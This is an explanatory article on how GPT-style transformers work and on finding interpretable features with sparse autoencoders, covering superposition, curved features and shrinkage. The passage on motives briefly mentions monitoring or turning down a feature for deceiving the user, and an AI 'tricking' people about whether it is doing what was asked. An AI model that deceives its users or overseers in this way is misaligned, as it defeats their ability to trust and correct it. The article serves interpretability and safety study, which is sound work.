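# Finding features in language models with dictionary learning, and why editing them is expected to make frontier AI safer

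## What happens inside a generative pretrained transformer?

A generative pretrained transformer, or GPT, is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are of this general kind. Everything inside such a network is a number, and few of these numbers mean anything to a person reading them. Dictionary learning is a method for splitting them into parts that people can name. Some AI safety researchers expect that developers who can name the parts of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) will be able to make it safer by editing the dangerous ones. Judging that expectation requires some knowledge of how a GPT works, most of which can be shown with a five-word fragment of text.

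### From five tokens to a sixth

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the fragment "So long and thanks for" as its first example. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words are mostly single tokens, so this fragment has five. Other languages are split into more tokens per word, and the textbook counts 27 tokens in a 12-word German sentence. The model then gives a probability to every token that could come next. In the textbook's illustration, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

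The model represents everything between the text and the probabilities as lists of numbers, called vectors. It has a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and the row for "thanks" is the vector it starts from whenever "thanks" appears. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses 12,288 numbers for each, according to the lecture notes *Transformers*. The vectors also have to include word order, and the simplest way to do this is to add a second vector to each token's vector to represent its position in the text.

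Each of the five vectors now passes through a stack of blocks, 96 of them in GPT-3. A block contains two layers, an attention layer and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"). Each layer computes a new vector and *adds* it to the one already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running sum as the residual stream. At any depth it is simply

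stream = starting vector + everything the attention layers have added so far + everything the MLP layers have added so far.

Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so a layer can delete something only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of a model do this. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the stream is the only channel through which the components of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions. The stream is therefore an obvious place to look for what the model has computed so far, and to intervene.

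Each token has its own stream, and only the attention layers move information between streams. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, show why a model needs this with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". Here "it" refers to the chicken, but if "tired" were replaced with "wide", "it" would refer to the road. The starting vector for "it" is the same in both cases, so any information about the chicken or the road has to come from other tokens. A GPT works from left to right, so when it processes "it", it cannot yet use the later word that determines which noun is meant, but attention can bring in information about both nouns.

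An attention layer consists of many heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies every stream vector by three matrices to give each token a "query", a "key" and a "value". It scores the current token's query against the keys of that token and every earlier one. The softmax function turns the scores into positive fractions that sum to one. The head then mixes the values in those proportions, and a fourth matrix converts the mixture back to the width of the stream. In the running example, the stream at "for" needs information from "So long" and "thanks", because many different words could follow "for" alone. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers could learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

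The MLP layer works on each stream separately. It holds a large number of hidden units, the neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, and in the simplest version a function named ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Every neuron that comes out above zero then adds its own particular vector to the stream, in proportion to its output. In symbols,

MLP(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂,

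where x is the stream vector (after a rescaling step that both kinds of layer apply to their input), W₁ and W₂ are matrices, and b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets. The resemblance to a brain cell is historical and goes no further than this. Elhage and colleagues give four neurons for every number in the stream as the typical ratio. At GPT-3's width that makes 49,152 neurons in a layer and about 4.7 million in the whole model.

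After the last block, the model uses only the vector at "for" to predict the next token. It compares this vector with one for each token in the vocabulary, which yields 50,257 scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin note that the stream mostly represents the current token in the lower blocks and usually represents the next token near the top. In this example, the vector at "for" changes from representing "for" to representing something close to "all" as it passes through the blocks.

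### Directions and dot products

An *activation* is the vector of numbers, written x, that a model computes at one point in the network for one token. The stream at "for" after block 40 is an activation, and so are the outputs of the 49,152 neurons in an MLP layer, taken together.

Three numbers describe an arrow in ordinary space, and 12,288 numbers describe an arrow in a space of 12,288 dimensions, where the arithmetic is the same. A *direction* is a way such an arrow can point, and we can write it as an arrow of length one. Much of the research on the insides of language models assumes that a model represents a property, such as the text being in French, by moving the activation along a particular direction.

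To find out how much of a direction is present, take the dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. Suppose the activation has only three numbers and the "French" direction is d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). For a token with activation (3, 4, 1),

(3 × 0.6) + (4 × 0.8) + (1 × 0) = 5.

For another token with activation (4, −3, 2), the sum is 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0, so the second token contains no French. Its first number is larger than the first token's, so comparing only those numbers would wrongly suggest that the second token contains more French.

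The same arithmetic works for editing. Adding 2d to the first activation gives (4.2, 5.6, 1) and raises the reading from 5 to 7. Subtracting 5d instead gives (0, 0, 1), which removes the French component and leaves the third number unchanged.

These readings are accurate only when the model's other directions are at right angles to d. Suppose the model also uses (1, 0, 0) to record that a text is about cooking. A token with five units of cooking and no French has the activation (5, 0, 0), so its reading on d is 3, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it has three units of French. Removing those three units would also reduce the cooking reading from 5 to 3.2. Real models probably use many directions that are slightly off the right angle, so some errors of both kinds are to be expected.

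The network relies on dot products too. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, scaled down by a constant. A neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights, then applies ReLU. The final score for "all" is the dot product of the last vector with the vector for "all". So if a property lies along a direction, any later layer can detect it in a single step. This is a fairly good reason to think that directions matter, but not that each one will match a concept people have a word for.

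A neuron is also a direction. In the space of an MLP layer's outputs, the second neuron is the direction (0, 1, 0, …), and a dot product with it returns only that neuron's output. There is less reason to study the individual numbers in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that if the whole stream were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. The 700th number in the stream is therefore an arbitrary axis, with no particular reason to represent anything.

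### Weights and activations

The numbers in the matrices and in the token table are the model's weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. A training algorithm sets their values by running the model on a passage of text, comparing the predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusting every weight slightly to make that token more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a working model. The weights stop changing when training ends, so the model uses the same weights for every user and every sentence.

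The model computes new activations for each token. The weights that turn "thanks" into a query are the same in a wedding speech and a resignation letter, but the activations at "thanks" differ because the earlier tokens differ.

A developer can therefore change a model's behaviour by editing either its weights or its activations. Changing the weights, by further training or by altering a matrix directly, affects every conversation from then on. Changing the activations leaves the weights alone and alters the numbers computed while the model runs, as with the 2d above. That edit lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it, and a developer can apply it to one user, one topic or one token. The two kinds of edit can overlap, since adding the same vector to a layer's output at every token amounts to changing one of that layer's constant offsets, which is an edit to the weights. Both require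 access to the inside of the model. Anyone can have that access for an open-weight model such as Llama, whose maker publishes the weights, but only the company has it for a closed model.

### Why having every number is not enough

A GPT's developer has all its weights and can record any activation, but nobody knows what the activations stand for. Recording the residual stream after each of GPT-3's 96 blocks produces about 5.9 million numbers for "So long and thanks for" and about 2.4 billion for a full input of 2,048 tokens.

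Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares understanding a neural network to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program file, a long string of machine instructions, and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. Someone with a complete copy of both may still understand nothing, because an instruction like y = x + 5 is meaningless until one knows what x and y are. Reverse engineers therefore divide the memory into variables and work out what each one holds. Ordinary software at least began as source code that somebody wrote, whereas with a neural network there was "never anything like source code in the middle", according to the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*.

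A developer also cannot test the model from the outside on every input, because there are more than 10²³ possible inputs of just five tokens.

A developer can't treat every neuron as a variable with one label, because some neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one such neuron in a very small language model at the AI company Anthropic, with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. The neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages that a browser sends to a web server). If its output is high, the text could be Korean or it could be a citation. Switching the neuron off to stop the model writing Korean would also interfere with its citations.

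The four need not have anything subtle in common. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for a common feature in what excites one image-model neuron, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Pictures generated to excite the neuron showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared feature. They also point out that when a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

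*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field by Bereska and Gavves (2024), reports that polysemantic neurons are common in transformers. The leading explanation, superposition, is that a model represents more properties than it has neurons, so it spreads each property over many neurons. Some researchers still study individual neurons, though. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of models, announced data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models on its blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026).

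The proposal is to analyse a model in terms of *features* instead of neurons. A feature is a property that the model represents and uses, and most researchers assume it is a direction in the space of the model's activations. A second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, searches a huge number of recorded activations for a set of directions such that each activation is roughly a sum of a few of them. People, or another AI model, then name each direction by looking at the text that activates it. Finally, a developer watches or edits the features that bear on safety, for instance by turning down a feature for deceiving the user. Bricken and colleagues write that a good decomposition would, among other things, let people monitor a network for a specific feature and change its behaviour predictably by changing a feature's value. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*,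 a lay account of that paper, gives the motive as wanting to know whether an AI is doing what people asked or tricking them into thinking it is. Finding the right directions would not be enough. The names also have to be right, and even a correctly named feature is of little use to a developer if turning it down also ruins the model's arithmetic.

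## What counts as a feature?

Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input, a direction in activation space, a variable that the model uses in its computation, or whatever a good dictionary returns. Often one feature fits all four definitions. For example, a model may represent "this text is in French" along one direction, which later layers use and an autoencoder finds. When the definitions refer to different things, a developer may edit a feature in one sense and leave it unchanged in another.

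If a feature is a property of the input, we still need to decide which properties count. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad, because "cat" and "car" look like features but "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. The second, any property people can understand, is too narrow. If AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on some chemical structure unknown to science, that would surely be a feature. The researchers settled, loosely, on the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and it is also hard to check because nobody can train such a network.

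A direction is easier to specify, but a researcher can extract information from it that the model never uses. A feature counts as a variable only if it passes a stricter test, in which changing it changes the model's output in the way the interpretation predicts. The variable sense matters most to anyone who wants to make a model safer by editing it.

The dictionary sense comes from the method. Bricken and colleagues approximate each activation as

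x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where b is a constant offset, each d is a direction and each f is how strongly that direction is active. They take no position on whether models really consist of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact. They do set conditions for a useful description. People should be able to say when each feature is active, its effects on later layers should fit that account, and the features together should explain a good share of what the layer does. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, simply refer to the units of their autoencoder as features. The more cautious word is *latent*, which leaves open whether the unit matches anything in the model.

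### One count, ten latents, six dimensions

Character counting is a clear case where the definitions conflict. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, such as old emails and court rulings. To place a line break correctly, the model has to track the number of characters since the last break, and that number is plainly a property of the input.

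The model stores the number of characters in a line of text along a curve, although this count also looks like a direction. A linear probe, which predicts the count from a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, fits almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). But the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of the curve's variation. A dictionary with 10 million latents had ten for the count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65.

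The character count is a variable too. The researchers took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the part of the activation in those six dimensions with the average for some other count. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Deleting the six dimensions made the model's predictions substantially worse only where the next token was a line break.

This counts as one feature if a feature is a property or a variable, ten if a feature is whatever the dictionary returns, and none if a feature has to be a single direction.

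### Features that add and scale

Most work on features starts from directions. The *linear representation hypothesis* is that a model represents features as directions and combines them by addition, so that an activation is f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a feature's direction and each f is how strongly that feature is present. The hypothesis concerns only how the model stores features. Working out whether a text is sarcastic, for example, may still take many layers of non-linear computation.

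Some of the evidence that features are directions is older than GPTs. Researchers found that with word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Elhage and colleagues point out that later layers can easily read a direction, and that a layer that has learned to respond to one can also do so on inputs unlike those in training. They think non-linear storage is possible but generally inefficient.

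Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the toy models, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that their definition had combined two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional, and the second is that they behave linearly, meaning that they add to one another and that a stronger feature is a longer vector. Olah cares mostly about linearity. He thinks that interpretability research would be "back to the drawing board" without it, but that most of the work could adapt to features with several dimensions. The character count fits a definition that requires only linearity, since a curve in six dimensions can still be added to everything else in the stream.

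### Three features in two dimensions

A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, and a 12,288-dimensional space has room for only 12,288. A language model could probably use far more features than that. The *superposition hypothesis* is that the model stores them along directions that are almost at right angles. The number of such directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Because these directions are not exactly at right angles, they produce the same kind of misreading as the French and cooking directions.

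The smallest useful example has three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866).

The dot product of any two of the three feature directions is −0.5. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 2, so that x = 2d₁ = (2, 0). The dot products of x with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into (2, 0, 0), the correct feature strengths, so in this case the three features share two dimensions without error.

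Adding one unit of feature 2 changes the activation to 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.866), and the reading after ReLU is (1.5, 0, 0). Feature 1 now reads as 1.5 instead of 2, and feature 2 reads as 0 instead of 1.

| True strengths | Activation | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0.866) | (1.5, 0, −1.5) | (1.5, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 0) | (1, 1.732) | (1, 1, −2) | (1, 1, 0) |
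| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When all three are present in equal amounts they cancel completely, and the activation is the same as if there were nothing there.

Whether crowding three features into two dimensions is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present on half of all tokens, independently of the others, then 75% of tokens with feature 1 also have at least one of the others, and the readings are mostly wrong. If each is present on 1% of tokens, that figure falls to about 2%. The alternative is to give two features an axis each and drop the third, which means missing the third feature every time it occurs. Crowding is clearly better for rare features, and most features that one can think of are rare. Few tokens, for example, have anything to do with Martin Luther King or the Golden Gate Bridge.

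### The toy models

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement without anyone building it in. They made up data in which each input is a list of n numbers, standing for the strengths of n imagined features. Each number is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise random between 0 and 1. A small network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

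h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the learned direction for one feature, and Wᵀh lists the dot products of h with those directions. The calculation is therefore the same as for the triangle, plus a learned offset b. Training reduces the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the same network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

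The formula for the error explains the difference. Storing a feature reduces the error, but overlap with other features increases it. When only feature i is active, at full strength, the overlap costs

the sum over every other feature j of Iⱼ · ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²,

where Iⱼ is the importance of feature j. A negative dot product therefore costs nothing, and in the triangle all of them are negative. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of about 0.31, so the network learns a slightly negative offset to remove the excess. What remains is the cost of inputs with several active features, and as sparsity rises these become too rare to matter much. In a network without ReLU, negative overlap costs as much as positive overlap, so crowding never pays.

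This shows that superposition happens in a small network under reasonably natural conditions, but it is weaker evidence about language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. They invented the features, so they knew what to look for, and in most of their experiments the features occurred independently, unlike features of real text. When they made features depend on each other, the network tended to put features that occur together at right angles and features that exclude each other in opposite directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress records of which words occur in passages of internet text. They conclude that the standard picture, in which overlap is noise for the ReLU to filter out, is incomplete for realistic data. Their networks grouped related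 words into clusters and arranged some of them in cycles, as real language models do.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to the first two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. Some researchers now argue that the field attributed too much to superposition.

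### Days of the week

Other features besides the character count also need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function from some of the possible inputs to a list of one or more numbers. A feature with several numbers counts as a single unit only if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of a place name would fail this test because they are roughly independent, so a researcher may as well treat them as two features. The breed of a dog would also fail if the model has a separate direction for each breed and no two breeds occur together.

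The days of the week seem to be a feature that needs more than one direction. In OpenAI's GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, the seven days lie in order around a circle, and so do the twelve months. A single direction cannot represent a circle. If the circle has radius 1, Tuesday and Sunday both have a value of 0.62 along Monday's direction, so it takes a second direction to tell them apart.

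Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right, and Meta's Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer nearly as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of 49 right, about as many as guessing would, so having a representation is evidently not enough to calculate with it.

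In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds days and months using the mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, rather than by moving around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from a months question into a plain addition prompt, the model usually answered with the number this explanation predicts, or with that number plus 100, and never with a month. The circle represents which month the question is about, so moving the point on it changes the answer, but the sum is a separate variable. The sum also needs more than one dimension, because the model represents it on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

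### A ring or seven spokes

Researchers also disagree about whether the space between two weekdays means anything. Olah, in a note for Anthropic, suggests that if "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is a reason to regard the circle as one continuous feature instead of a collection of separate ones. Engels and colleagues reported a result of this kind, with "very late on Monday" shifted towards Tuesday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the seven days in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B and pushed activations along it. The model's answers moved steadily from one day to the next, but jumped between days that are not neighbours when the activations were pushed along a straight line instead.

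Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, re-examined the same model and reached a different conclusion. The time of day did shift the activation around the ring, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant words such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. When they moved activations around the ring in an early layer and let the rest of the network process the change, the output hardly changed near each day and switched quickly between days. Uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps between days on the ring either, and mostly pulled the activation towards the centre.

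The later experiments are more convincing because they directly test whether the model uses the gaps. They also suggest that the smooth result came from intervening so close to the output. If they are right, the weekdays are something like seven single directions that happen to share a plane, and the simple view is partly right. But as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, this may not extend far, because days of the week are discrete, unlike a quantity such as colour.

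The character count is a better example of a curved feature. Points on the curve between two latents correspond to counts that occur in ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a straight line would not work because, to keep 150 counts distinguishable along one direction, the model would have to make the vector for 150 enormously longer than the vector for 1. Bending the line into extra dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart at similar lengths. It also makes it easy to compare the current count with the line's width. One attention head rotates the curve for the count so that it lines up, at a small offset, with the curve for the width, which makes their dot product large only when the line is nearly full. If each quantity were a single number, the dot product would be their product, which has no such peak.

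### What a search for single directions finds

An autoencoder rebuilds activations from single directions, whatever shape the model's features have. It can still help researchers find curved features. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping latents that point in similar directions, and Gurnee and colleagues noticed the counting curve because a family of latents kept appearing together. But the autoencoder splits a curve into separate latents, and someone has to recognize that they belong together. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax" on the interpretation.

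*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that latents can represent a curve. In the best case, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole curve, as two directions can span a circle. In the other, each latent covers one stretch of the curve. The researchers trained five types of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and found a mixture of the two, with more latents than the shape requires and a good deal of redundancy. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some latents that respond to the last digit and others that respond to the decade. Grouping latents by direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not reliably recover the shapes. Grouping them by which ones are active together worked better, and revealed a curve that nobody had been looking for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

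They argue that this explains several known complaints about autoencoders. Two training runs could divide the same curve at different places and so return different latents. A latent that covers one stretch of the curve may make little sense without its neighbours. Both explanations are plausible, but they would need separate tests before anyone could attribute most of these problems to curvature. It is also unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, found few interpretable shapes, and could not explain why.

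Curved features are less of a problem for monitoring than for editing. Any one point on a curve, such as "exactly 50 characters", still defines a direction, so a developer who wants to detect one fixed property can look for that direction and ignore the rest of the shape. But at 50 characters, two of Haiku's ten count latents are active, and switching one of them off would probably produce an activation that lies off the curve and matches no count well. Gurnee and colleagues changed the count by replacing all six dimensions at once, which they could do only because they had already worked out the shape.

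## How does a sparse autoencoder find features?

Dictionary learning takes a large collection of activations and finds both a set of directions and how strongly each direction is present in each activation. Knowing either would make the other much easier to find, but researchers start with neither. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with only two layers, and training it to rebuild every activation from a few latents teaches it both together. Researchers don't specify in advance which features it should find.

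### One round of training

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers first collect activations from one place in the model. Bricken and colleagues ran their one-layer model on 40 million passages and recorded the outputs of its MLP neurons at 250 tokens from each. They shuffled these 10 billion activations so that each batch mixed many kinds of text. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet because it is narrower than an MLP layer, so working with it takes less compute, and because they expected to find abstract features there. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4.

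The next step is to multiply all the activations by one constant, so that their average squared length equals their number of dimensions. Activations are much larger in some models than in others, so without this step the same training settings would have different effects on different models.

The encoder then turns each activation x into a list of latent values:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc).

Each latent has one row in W_enc and one offset in b_enc, and it computes its value the same way a neuron in an MLP layer does. An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation has numbers. The SAEs in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) each have about 32,000 latents, 43 times the width of GPT-2's residual stream and 8 times the width of Llama's.

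The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the latents:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, and each column is the direction d for one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds up the results.

A latent's encoder row and decoder column often point in different directions, because the column represents the feature, while the row has to detect it without responding to similar features. Bricken and colleagues found that when several latents have similar columns, their rows tilt further apart. Neel Nanda replicated their work and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's row and column, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle.

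The training algorithm scores the result with a loss, which it tries to make as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …).

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² measures what the SAE failed to rebuild. The rest is the *L1 penalty*, which adds up the latent values and so discourages the SAE from using many latents at once. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each latent value is multiplied by the length of its column, ‖d‖, because otherwise the SAE could halve every latent value and double every column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues had prevented this by fixing every column's length at one.

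Finally, the algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. To reduce the squared error, it moves each decoder column towards the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild, in proportion to the latent's value. Suppose the true feature is d₁ = (1, 0), the activation is (2, 0), and a latent's row and column are both (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees off. The latent's value is 1.6, so the reconstruction is (1.28, 0.96) and the leftover is (0.72, −0.96). Adding 0.16 times the leftover moves the column to about (0.92, 0.45), which is 26 degrees off. On other tokens the leftover also contains other features, but these vary from token to token, while the pull towards d₁ recurs.

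The algorithm repeats this with each new batch. In April 2024, Anthropic suggested 200,000 steps with 2,048 or 4,096 activations each, for a total of roughly 400 to 800 million. The penalty starts at zero and rises to its full strength over the first 5% of the steps.

### What the penalty does

The three directions at 120 degrees show why squared error alone is not enough. They add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three latents leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The activation x = 2d₁ is therefore equal to 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃, and to endlessly many other combinations. All of them have zero error, but the L1 penalty tells them apart. With λ = 0.2 and columns of length one, the losses are:

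| Latent values | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1) | (2, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (1.9, 0, 0) | (1.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| (1.8, 0, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

The penalty correctly favours using one latent over three, but it also makes the best value for that latent 1.9 when the feature's true strength is 2. Lowering the value from 2 to 1.9 adds 0.01 to the squared error but takes 0.02 off the penalty. This systematic underestimate is called *shrinkage*. When only one feature is present, the best value is its strength minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. Here, a feature of strength 2 loses 5%, one of strength 0.5 loses 20%, and one of strength 0.1 disappears. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan,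 Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of λ = 1, where the best reconstruction of 1 is ½.

A larger λ makes the description sparser but less accurate. Anthropic's April 2024 update includes results for SAEs with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of a four-layer model. The last column shows how well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, on a scale from 0% (as bad as replacing the activation with all zeros) to 100% (as good as using the real activation).

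| λ | Active latents per token | Normalised squared error | Prediction quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.10 | 96% |
| 5 | 33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.25 | 84% |

Losses with different values of λ are not comparable, so we can't use the loss to choose between these rows. Anthropic picks the value whose latents prove most useful for later analysis.

### One pass or a long search

The encoder can also get the strengths wrong when two features are present. If its rows equal the three directions and it has no offsets, it outputs (1.5, 0, 0) for x = 2d₁ + d₂, as plain dot products did, with a loss of 1.05. Searching for the strengths with the lowest loss gives (1.8, 0.8, 0), with a loss of 0.56. These strengths are somewhat shrunk but include both features. The dictionary is correct in both cases, so the error comes from the encoder, which makes only one pass. Changing its rows could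 fix this pair of features, but the encoder would then get 2d₁ + d₃ wrong.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this for simplified SAEs, in which the rows equal the columns and there is no penalty. Such an SAE is only guaranteed to recover the true features if they are extremely sparse, so that two are almost never present together. In one example with the same three directions, the true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Real SAEs have offsets and separate encoder weights, so they may do somewhat better.

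Older methods of dictionary learning search for the combination of directions that best rebuilds each activation. The best known, K-SVD (2006), alternates between two steps. First, it keeps the directions fixed and searches for the few that best rebuild each activation, along with their strengths. Then it keeps fixed which activations use which directions, and recomputes each direction to fit the activations that use it. Unlike an SAE, K-SVD has no encoder that learns a quick rule for computing the strengths from an activation, so it has to search again for each new one.

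Bricken and colleagues tried several of the older methods before choosing SAEs, partly because SAEs could easily handle billions of activations. They also worried that a thorough search might be "too strong" and find features that the model itself can't detect, because each layer has to process its input in a single pass, as the encoder does. If no later layer can detect d₂ in 2d₁ + d₂, a method that finds it there is describing something the model doesn't use.

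The argument about scale has weakened. In a blog post, the Stanford AI Lab estimates that a simple implementation of K-SVD would take over 30 days to produce a useful dictionary for a language model, and reports that a redesigned version takes eight minutes. The redesigned version is competitive with SAEs on all six measures of a standard benchmark. The researchers suggest that when two such different methods score about the same, both may be close to the limit of what is possible. The worry about strength remains, because a good benchmark score does not show that the model can use the features K-SVD finds.

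### From images of nature to a one-layer transformer

The idea of explaining data with a few active parts comes partly from neuroscience. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained an algorithm to rebuild small patches of nature photographs from a few active units. Although they had not programmed it to detect edges, its units came to respond to edges at particular places and angles, much like cells in the brain's primary visual cortex.

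Bricken and colleagues trace how dictionary learning reached language models. Researchers first used it on word vectors. In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied it to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer. Their dictionary had fewer directions than the residual stream had dimensions, so it could not have separated features in superposition. Lee Sharkey and colleagues then trained SAEs with more latents than dimensions on a one-layer transformer. In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues did the same for a six-layer model and found the SAE latents much easier to interpret than the model's neurons.

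*Towards Monosemanticity*, which Bricken and colleagues published in October 2023, examined a simpler model in far more detail. They trained two one-layer transformers, identical except for their random starting weights, on 100 billion tokens each. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the outputs of the 512 MLP neurons. They chose a single layer because its features affect the next-token scores almost directly, so their effects are easy to check. But features in a one-layer model are also more likely to be simple directions, so the results might not carry over to larger models.

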